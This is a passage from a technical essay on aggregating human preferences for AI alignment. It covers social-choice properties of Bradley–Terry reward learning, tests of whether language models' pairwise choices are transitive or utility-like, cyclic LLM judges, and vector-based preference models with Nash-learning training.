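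However, the majority in this theorem is a single person's label for each pair. Suppose that for each pair of colours, a developer picks one of the five people at random to compare them. Red always beats green. Blue beats red with probability 60%, and independently beats green with probability 60%. Blue therefore wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, while red wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. Reward learning follows the labels every time, yet red comes first more often than blue, even though most people prefer blue to either alternative.

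A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If people with these tastes labelled thousands of similar prompts, a network that treated the prompts alike would learn the average rates and rank red first again. So the theorem probably explains less of RLHF's success than Xiao and colleagues suggest. Another explanation, which seems at least as likely, is that annotators agree about most of the comparisons that matter.

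Xiao and colleagues' other proposal does protect the majority. The developer asks several annotators about each pair and trains only on the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. Blue beats two colours, red one and green none, so blue comes first. If the annotators have complete rankings, this method satisfies all four conditions. For instance, if everyone prefers A to B, A beats B and every response that B beats, so A has more wins.

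Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes. A majority of 51% then has the same effect on training as one of 99%. In the Pell Grant example, the 42% of choices in favour of including the grant would disappear from the data.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

If a reward model can score each response independently, Bradley–Terry training at least gives one response a higher score than another when every annotator prefers it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail if the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features of the response. A reward model is linear in this sense if developers keep the embedding fixed and train only a final linear layer.

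Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In one example of this construction, each response has two features, and each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights are 1 and 3 for 60% of the annotators, and −1 and 0 for the other 40%.

| Response | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 |
| A′ | 1.99, 1 | 4.99 | −1.99 |
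| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 |
| B′ | 0.99, 1 | 3.99 | −0.99 |
| C′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C. But if annotators always choose the response they prefer, Bradley–Terry training on all their comparisons gives weights of about 0.27 and 0.01. C′ then scores about −0.003 and C scores 0, so the reward model wrongly ranks C above C′.

This happens because the same two weights determine all 15 differences in score. Most comparisons are between responses that are far apart, and the training loss depends mainly on those. C and C′ are so similar that ranking them correctly would barely reduce the loss, while changing the weights enough to do so would worsen the fit to other comparisons. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, since 60% of annotators have the same ranking and the linear reward with weights 1 and 3 would reproduce it.

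Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the logistic curve. For every convex training loss, apart from some trivial ones, there are annotators and features for which the trained linear reward violates both conditions. Training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. No rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only which option each majority prefers. The Copeland rule satisfies both conditions when scores are free, but its ranking may be one that no linear reward can produce.

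They therefore designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which works within these limits. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most others by a majority. It fills each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies both conditions and majority consistency, and a response in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up her ranking. A computer can apply the rule efficiently by solving a series of linear programs.

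According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that unanimity also fails for richer classes of reward model. Dong and colleagues report that, in the same work, Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to reweight the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss so that training satisfies both conditions.

Real annotators are rarely unanimous. A score difference of 0.003 also seems negligible, but Halpern and colleagues warn that later training can magnify small differences in reward if it pushes the language model hard towards high scores. Ge and colleagues' rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires the majority's choice for every pair and a list of the pairs on which everyone agrees. They suggest estimating both by sampling, but a developer who collects one label for each pair can't tell a unanimous preference from a narrow majority.

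## Language models' own choices

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between pairs of options, then tested whether a single score for each option accounts for the choices. They call these choices preferences without assuming that a language model wants anything. A model doesn't get tired or remember its earlier answers, so these experiments avoid some of the problems Tversky and his successors had with students.

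### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and told each model to reply only "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it would prefer. By default, an algorithm selected about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs for being informative. The researchers asked about each selected pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, so a model that always picks the first option is recorded as choosing each event 50% of the time.

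They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which the utility of each event x follows a bell curve with its own mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The mean serves as the event's score. To test the fit, they checked how often the scores predicted the more frequent choice in pairs they had left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o the scores were right 92.0% of the time, against 50.3% for a simulated subject that answered at random. Across the 23 language models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.756 with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was then a common measure of capability.

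Mazeika and colleagues also report that preference cycles became rarer, with the probability of a cycle among three random events falling below 1% for the largest language models. Their figure for GPT-4o is a logarithm of −1.61, which would mean about 2.5% in base 10. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

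These results are good evidence that a single ranking predicts most of a capable language model's choices. They are much weaker evidence that one set of scores reproduces how often the model chooses each option, because the accuracy measure counts only which option the model prefers. The events also range in importance from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new fundamental particle, and choices between events that far apart are easy to predict.

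### Scores and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the scores work as utilities for gambles. They included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery from the choices. They then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.874 between the gap and MMLU results. The gap also shrank with capability, with a correlation of −0.676, when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, one option was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, and its outcomes were victories by particular candidates.

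The test is stricter than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because it requires the scores from choice rates to match the utilities for gambles. Suppose the worst, middle and best outcomes have scores of 0, 1 and 3, but the chooser's utilities for gambles are 0, 2 and 3. She is then indifferent between the middle outcome and a lottery that gives a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so the lottery also gets a score of 1. The probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores is 2, so the test records a gap of 1 even though she maximises expected utility.

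A large gap is therefore ambiguous. A small gap would be strong evidence that a single function serves both purposes, but a correlation with capability shows only that the gap shrinks as models become more capable.

### Testing strong stochastic transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for violations that a ranking can hide. They tested seven language models with publicly downloadable weights on four tasks of 50 items each. Two of the tasks, which have correct answers, ask which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment.

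The researchers gave each language model all 1,225 pairs in each task. They used four wordings, with and without an instruction to play a role such as a professional comedian, and showed each pair in both orders. They labelled the items with random letters instead of always using A and B.

Chawla and colleagues measure the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 69% of the time, the shortfall is 84 − 69 = 15 percentage points. They order each triple by Borda count, calculate its shortfall (zero if there is none) and average over all triples.

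Random variation alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they assumed that each win rate depends only on the difference between two items' Borda counts, fitted the best non-decreasing curve to this relationship, and simulated choices from the curve 1,000 times. They used Borda counts in place of the unknown scores, an approximation that Chawla and colleagues justify for scores that are close together.

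The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases, and this held when each combination of wording and order was analysed separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

The letters remain a possible cause. In the published procedure, the researchers draw two letters for each pair of items and keep each letter with the same item in every prompt for that pair. A language model that tends to pick certain letters would therefore favor the same item under every wording and in both orders. If all the items were equally good and letters alone decided the choices, about a quarter of the triples would form cycles. Chawla and colleagues mention the option of repeating the analysis with fixed letters, but they focus on wording and order.

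### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a language model's answers mix several consistent orderings, which it may have acquired from authors and annotators with different values. Their statistical model first draws one of up to five sets of scores at random. The choice then either follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that set or, with some probability, is a coin toss.

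They summarise each fit by its effective number of components, which is e raised to the entropy of the weights. Two equally likely orderings count as 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
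| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning the sampling algorithm had not settled on a reliable answer. Four of the 29 fits are marked this way. The 29 include one fit to human answers to the moral dilemmas.

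On those dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B seems to combine almost five orderings, while one is enough for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's ordering favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. It resembles the most common human ordering (rank correlation 0.68), which has a weight of 59%. A second human ordering, with a weight of 26%, favours doctors and executives.

The value of 4.89 is close to the limit of five that the researchers set. In their tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. It seems safe to conclude that one set of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't fit DeepSeek's answers, but not that DeepSeek has five moral outlooks.

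The eight entries of 1.00 are a problem for the explanation. A single set of scores with occasional coin tosses always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, yet all eight combinations of language model and task have significant excess violations. The excess is 7.7 percentage points for OLMo on half-lives, almost as large as DeepSeek's on the moral dilemmas, and 3.3 points for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. Something other than a mixture of orderings must be responsible in these cases, unless the fitting method missed components.

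### Predicting new pairs

Because a mixture has more parameters than a single set of scores, Chawla and colleagues also tested it on pairs it had not been fitted to. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the win rates in each group from the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, with or without coin tosses. It reduced mean squared error most for half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

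This is the best evidence for their view, because a preference for certain letters couldn't produce it. Each pair has its own random letters, so a letter bias in the pairs used for fitting wouldn't help predict choices in the pairs left out. The gain must come from a pattern in how the language model treats the items themselves.

But the gains were small or absent for jokes and cities, including tasks where the fits had used several components, such as OLMo's 4.86 on cities. The comparison also included only statistical models based on the Bradley–Terry curve. Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each option its own variance, might have captured some of the same pattern with one ordering.

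### Noise that differs between options

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they name Mazeika and colleagues' model as one they are testing. In a random utility model, each option's utility is a fixed score plus random variation, and a person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Chawla and colleagues assume that the variation is independent and identically distributed across options. The probability of a choice then depends only on the difference between the two options' scores, and strong stochastic transitivity follows.

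Mazeika and colleagues don't make that assumption. Let A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then:

- A beats B with probability Φ(1/√1), or 84%.
- B beats C with probability Φ(1/√16), or 60%.
- A beats C with probability Φ(2/√16), or 69%.

These are the rates in the earlier example, which had a shortfall of 15 points. C's utility varies so much that it often beats even A. Each option still has a fixed average utility, and ranking the options by those averages gives the same order as the majority choices.

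So the violations don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model. A majority cycle would refute it, because under that model the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues show one such cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is one of 19,600 triples, and they selected it as an illustration.

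A mixture of orderings is also a random utility model in the broader sense of the term, because each choice uses utilities from a randomly drawn ordering. Rejecting strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out models with independent and identically distributed noise, but leaves many other random utility models possible. The triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to Tversky's students would test the mixture more directly, since every mixture of transitive orderings must satisfy it.

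### Cities have a true order

Most of the language models also violated strong stochastic transitivity when comparing city populations, even though a population is a single number and comparing populations can never produce a cycle. DeepSeek-R1 14B was especially inconsistent about Denver, which was the 19th largest American city. Two of the model's components, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third, while its dominant component ranked it 41st. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated the condition, compared with 5.7% of all triples.

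Suppose, as a simplification, that a language model ranks Denver third 41% of the time and 41st the rest of the time, but always ranks the other cities correctly. It then chooses the 10th largest city over the 20th every time, and chooses each of them over Denver 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to choose the 10th largest city over Denver every time. The violation is large, even though a single scalar, city size, represents the facts perfectly and the model's majority choices still form an order.

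Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the moral dilemmas, where they think the components reflect different values. The choice data alone can't establish that distinction, because a judge who is uncertain about a single moral quantity could produce the same pattern as a judge with several incompatible values. The violations show that simple scores don't reproduce the language model's choice rates, but they don't show whether one number can measure what the model is judging. Similarly, Gemma 4 31B's single component doesn't prove that one number can capture the moral claims of the people in the dilemmas.

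### More of a good thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) replied directly to Mazeika and colleagues. They argued that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also carry over to altered versions of the options. They used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 original events. For example, a statement about protecting wildlife might become one of seven describing increasing levels of protection.

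The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If any link function with fixed scores is correct, a better version must do at least as well against every opponent, so the seven win rates should never fall as the versions improve. Across 16 language model configurations, only 59.5% of the series met this standard. The models picked the better version about 97% of the time when two versions of the same event were compared directly, but they didn't always favour it more against other statements.

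The test is hard to pass. Even if the true rates rose evenly from 20% to 80%, 20 independent trials at each step would usually produce at least one accidental dip. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the randomness in the language models' answers to its minimum. But the lowest score, 10.1%, came from a language model whose rates they calculated from its exact output probabilities. For that model even a tiny dip counts as a failure, while the others' rates come in steps of 5 points, which often hides small differences. The test can also be too lenient, because a language model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, partly because its win rates hardly changed from one version to the next.

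The overall trend was clearly upward. For about 95% of the events, the strength of a version helped predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. As in Mazeika and colleagues' results, a score captures much of the pattern but doesn't reproduce every rate.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence rises with scale. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Three versions of one system are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models, particularly when the measure is different, but the results show that a larger language model isn't always more consistent.

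### Choices with consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found a trend closer to the original one. They gave 20 language models pairs of questions, most of them from the website Quora, and required each model to answer the question it chose. The probability of a cycle in a model's choices correlated at −0.67 with a general index of capability.

Some of this trend reflects some language models' habit of favoring the first option, or the second, regardless of content. If each pair appears once, in random order, a language model that always picks the first option will produce cycles in about a quarter of triples. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six language models with the strongest such habits, the correlation fell to −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the correlation after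 exclusions was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting what a language model will do when it sees each pair once. But averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, makes more sense for testing whether scores can represent the model's preferences between the options themselves.

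### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other systems' answers because human judges are slow and expensive. Some leaderboards reduce the number of comparisons by having the judge compare every system with the same baseline. This can produce a misleading ranking if the judge's preferences are cyclic. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A even though the judge prefers A to B.

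How often choices form a cycle depends on the model acting as judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The study treats a triple of answers as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. If the rates cover only the remaining triples, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in at least a third of them on average, compared with a quarter of all triples.

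*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, than with a weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B. But when the judges compared answers in pairs, asking them to reason step by step produced more cycles, even though it made their verdicts more accurate. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the task and the language model. A judge can be inaccurate and still transitive, because a fixed but mistaken ranking never produces a cycle.

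*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for cycles in an LLM judge's preferences on individual prompts, using groups of three systems with larger or smaller gaps between their overall win rates. According to *ELSPR* (2025), the study also tried six prompt templates to make the judge more consistent, but the improvement was limited.

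## Preference models that give up the single score

When comparisons contain cycles, no set of scores can reproduce them, but a model that scores pairs of responses can. The most direct way to build one is to train a network that reads a prompt and two responses together and predicts which response people prefer. Its predictions need not be transitive. However, comparing every pair among 100 responses to a prompt takes 4,950 runs of the network, while a reward model needs only 100 runs to score them all. Swapping the order of the two responses can also change the network's prediction.

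In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the General Preference Model, an alternative that needs less computation. Its network processes one response at a time, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into the log-odds of preferring one response to the other. Comparing every pair among 100 responses again takes only 100 runs of the network, plus simple arithmetic for the 4,950 comparisons.

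### From scores to vectors

In the simplest version, each response has a vector of two numbers, (a, b). The log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

s(1, 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation can't matter.

If b is 1 for every response, the vectors are (r, 1) and the formula gives r₁ − r₂. This is the Bradley–Terry model with r as the score. If all the vectors have length 1 instead, the formula gives the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. Suppose A, B and C point in the directions 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are each 120 degrees, which has a sine of 0.87, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. Shortening the vectors to a length of about 0.89 gives the cycle with win rates of 2/3.

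Preferences can form a cycle only if the response vectors (a, b) do not all lie on one side of a line through the origin. For example, if b is positive for every response, response 1 beats response 2 exactly when a₁/b₁ is greater than a₂/b₂. The ratio a/b then ranks all the responses, so there can be no cycle.

Two numbers per response are enough for any three responses, but not for any four. The formula implies that

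s(A, B)·s(C, D) − s(A, C)·s(B, D) + s(A, D)·s(B, C) = 0.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D beats all three. Then s(A, B) and s(B, C) are positive and the other four values are negative, so all three terms of the sum are negative, and so is the sum. Vectors of two numbers therefore cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use longer vectors, split into pairs of numbers. Each pair contributes to the log-odds by the same formula, with a weight that the network computes from the prompt. They prove that long enough vectors can reproduce any table of log-odds. Ten responses form 45 pairs. Bradley–Terry scores provide 9 free parameters for fitting the log-odds of those pairs, while vectors of two, four, six, eight and ten numbers provide 17, 30, 39, 44 and 45 respectively. Vectors of ten numbers can therefore fit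 any table for ten responses exactly, including any noise.

### Fishburn's theory of gambles

Zhang and colleagues trace their formula to research on games, but Peter Fishburn had used skew-symmetric functions in decision theory since 1982. The theory in his 1988 book on nonlinear utility replaces the utility u(x) of each outcome with a number φ(x, y) for each pair of outcomes, where φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). A person prefers gamble X to gamble Y if the average of φ(x, y) is positive when x and y are drawn independently from X and Y. Setting φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) gives expected utility. Other choices of φ allow preferences that violate independence, and some also allow cycles.

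For instance, the theory can accommodate the Allais paradox. With prizes in millions of francs, let φ(500, 100) = 0.05, φ(100, 0) = 1 and φ(500, 0) = 1.2. The average of φ for A against B is

0.01 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

and for D against C it is

0.10 × 0.11 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.89 × 1.2 − 0.90 × 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.008.

Both are positive, so the person chooses A and D. Expected utility would require φ(500, 0) to equal the sum of the other two values, 1.05, and she would then choose C. This requirement is the same cycle test as before, applied to φ instead of log-odds.

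The version with two numbers per outcome, a and b, also has a precedent in what economists now call weighted utility, which Soo Hong Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed in 1979. In their model, a person ranks gambles by the ratio of the average of a to the average of b, where b is always positive.

Fishburn's φ and Zhang's log-odds have different meanings, though. Multiplying φ by 10 would leave every preference between gambles unchanged, but multiplying the log-odds by 10 would turn a 60% majority into a 98% one.

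### A mixture in place of the best response

In a cycle no response is best, because some other response beats each one. But there is always a mixture, a random choice among the responses with fixed probabilities, that no rival beats more than half the time. This follows from a theorem about games that John von Neumann proved in 1928. In this case the game has two players who each pick a response, and the player whose response a random annotator prefers wins. The game treats both players alike, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time, and the theorem implies that each has a strategy that guarantees at least half. Fishburn studied these mixtures, usually called maximal lotteries, as a voting rule, and *Jackpot!* takes its title from that name.

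When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A at equal rates, the mixture is one third of each. Against this mixture, each response ties with itself, beats one of the others and loses to the other. If the rates are unequal, each response's share is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. The majorities exceed 50% by 10, 20 and 40 points, so the mixture is 2/7 A, 4/7 B and 1/7 C. C has the smallest share, although it wins the most comparisons overall and would get the highest Bradley–Terry score.

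If one response beats every other response by a majority, the mixture consists of that response alone. In the example of five people and three colours, that response is blue, while Bradley–Terry training puts red first. But the mixture gives no extra weight to people with more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, it leaves the grant out, as Bradley–Terry training does.

### Nash learning

A language model is already a mixture of responses, because it samples them at random. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training the model to produce a mixture that no rival mixture can beat. They called their method Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

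*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes the method in two stages. Developers first train a model of pairwise preferences, which need not be transitive. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Both the policy and the opponent are penalized for moving away from the original language model, so the solution is usually a compromise between that model and the unbeatable mixture.

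Many later methods rely on self-play. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO; Wu and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training makes the responses with high win rates more likely, and the next round starts from the updated policy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* lists eight game-based methods that followed Nash learning, including one with more than two players.

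One of the eight is Zhang and colleagues' own General Preference Optimization (GPO), which changes the target by replacing win rates with average log-odds. In the uneven cycle above, the log-odds are about 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20, and the mixture becomes 24.6% A, 63.7% B and 11.7% C. A beats this mixture 51.7% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the target, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. But their experiments evaluate the policy from each of three rounds separately. When preferences are cyclic, successive policies can circle the target even though their average converges to it.

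### A Markov chain

Koriyama and Liang consider Nash learning too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst opponent. In their alternative, a language model starts from one response and repeatedly replaces it with another. The probability of moving from x to y is proportional to

p(y)·exp(U(x, y)),

where p(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, and U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x, for example by the log-odds. After many replacements the probabilities of the responses settle down, and these final probabilities are the new policy.

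If U is a difference of scores, this method, Nash learning and ordinary RLHF all produce the same policy. If U is nearly a difference of scores, the Markov chain and Nash learning still agree closely. Their first step then nearly reproduces RLHF, with each response's average advantage over the original model's responses as its score. The second step adds most of the correction for cycles, so Koriyama and Liang suggest that two rounds of training may be enough in practice.

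The speed of the chain depends on how well scores can approximate U. If the scores are chosen to minimize their largest error, e, and e is less than about 0.8, each step reduces the distance to the final policy to at most e times its previous value. For the cycle with win rates of 2/3, e is 0.69. If e were 0.1, each step would remove at least 90% of the distance. The guaranteed speed is therefore highest when scores approximate U well, which is also when the chain has least to add to RLHF.

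So far, the method is supported only by mathematical arguments and a simulation with 20 options. Koriyama and Liang also argue that users could apply the chain themselves by asking for replacements until they are satisfied. In their example, three annotators have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the first wants A. She needs an average of three attempts if responses are drawn at random, and two if each replacement is the response that beats the current one. But random draws without repeats would also take an average of two.

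### Putting a score back

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes, gives each response both a score r and a vector. The log-odds are

r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B),

where s comes from the vectors as before. A response with a high enough r beats all the others, whatever cycle they form among themselves. Three numbers per response can thus represent a cycle and an overall winner together, which is impossible with two.

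The researchers confirmed this on artificial data. Models with two-number vectors failed to learn the cycles, and models with four-number vectors learned more slowly and less accurately than the hybrid. The researchers also claim that no fixed vector length lets a plain vector model add a winner to every cycle. This is wrong if the model only has to represent which response beats which, because their own construction with four numbers works for a cycle of any length. The claim can be true only if the model must also reproduce the exact log-odds within the cycle.

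Like HodgeRank, the hybrid divides preferences into a score and a cycle, but its network doesn't have to keep the two parts separate. A clean separation requires the vectors to average zero, so that their contributions cancel over all opponents. In one trained model, where every vector had length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may have captured some of what belongs in the score. The size of the vector part therefore doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

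*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a weighting schedule to SPPO for training language models. In round t, the schedule multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t, so the vectors have no weight in the first round. In the third round, the last in the experiments, the vectors still have a weight of only 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the scores.

The researchers tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After correction for answer length, the win rate was 41.9% with the schedule, 40.6% with constant weights and 38.7% with a reversed schedule that favours the vectors. This suggests that training benefits from emphasising the scores. It is less clear whether the vectors help at all, because the researchers didn't try the schedule with the scores alone.

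### Cycles or flexibility

Zhang and colleagues first tested their vector model on cycles they constructed from a dataset that rates each response separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. They picked triples of responses in which, say, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on another comparison. On four small datasets of these cycles, the vector model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No single score can get more than about 67% right, because it must get at least one of the three comparisons in each cycle wrong.

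This confirms that a network can learn cyclic preferences, but it isn't evidence that annotators have them, because these cycles come from changing the criterion, which is a kind of hidden context.

They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later repeated the test and added the hybrid.

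| Network | Experiment | Bradley–Terry | Vectors of two numbers | Hybrid with three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 80.3% | – |
| Gemma 2B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

Each RewardBench item pairs a better response with a worse one to the same prompt, so a single score could get every item right, and the gains can't come from predicting cycles in the test. Vectors might still help a network learn from inconsistent training data, but the table suggests a simpler explanation for most of the largest gain. Zhang and colleagues magnified the log-odds tenfold when they trained their own model, and they don't describe doing so for the Bradley–Terry model. The second team used the same magnification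 for all its models, and the gap on Gemma fell from 5.5 points to 1.2.

On the harder RewardBench 2, the vector model has no consistent advantage. With Llama, it scored 70.1% or 69.7%, depending on the length of the vectors, compared with 70.1% for Bradley–Terry and 71.0% for the hybrid. The researchers emphasise the hybrid's results on questions with several correct answers, where it scored 74.5% and the other two scored 73.5%. These percentages imply a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid got one more question right than each of the others.

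Changes that have little to do with cycles made a similar difference. Letting the vectors in a larger hybrid have any length raised its overall score from 70.7% to 71.3%, above every model in the main comparison.

The results for trained language models depend on whether win rates are corrected for answer length. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with vectors to policies trained with Bradley–Terry rewards in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The vector policies had the higher raw win rate in all 12, but the Bradley–Terry policies were ahead in 10 after the correction. In the most extreme case, the vector policy's answers were 65% longer on average.

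Longer answers may cover more of what people want, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the same policy also scored lower than its Bradley–Terry counterpart on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (7.54 against 8.26 out of 10).

The evidence that vectors improve language models by capturing real cycles is weak. A better experiment would collect many votes on every pair among several responses to the same prompt, then check whether vectors predict new votes better than scores do mainly where the cycle sums are large. Even then, the benefit may be small, since Xing estimates that the cycles in Arena's votes matter little for prediction.

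### Responses that people can't compare

The General Preference Model does not require transitivity, but it keeps completeness because it assigns a probability to every pair. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes completeness instead, by letting an expert label two trajectories as incomparable. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that an agent goes through.

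Suppose a delivery robot can take a quick route past a school or a slow one along a canal, and the expert has no view on which is better. If she had to choose, her answers might look like a tie. But if the routes were equally good, cutting ten seconds from the quick one would make it better than the other. If she still has no view after that improvement, the original routes were incomparable, and a single score can't represent such an incomplete preference.

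Drago and colleagues infer a reward with several dimensions, which in this example might be speed and safety. One route dominates another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. Dominance is transitive, so it never produces a cycle, but it can leave many routes undominated. Some reward models for language have separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, but adding these scores restores a complete ranking.

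Vector rewards are also harder to learn. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the difference between two scores, so a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Drago and colleagues prove that, with several objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss.

The two routes show how the loss can fail to be convex. The label "incomparable" fits well if the quick route is much faster and much less safe, or if it is much slower and much safer. Halfway between these possibilities, the routes are equally fast and equally safe, and the label fits badly. The loss is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, so it isn't convex. Training may settle on the wrong reward as a result, and the researchers' bound on the model's error includes a term for this that doesn't vanish.

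### Working without a single score

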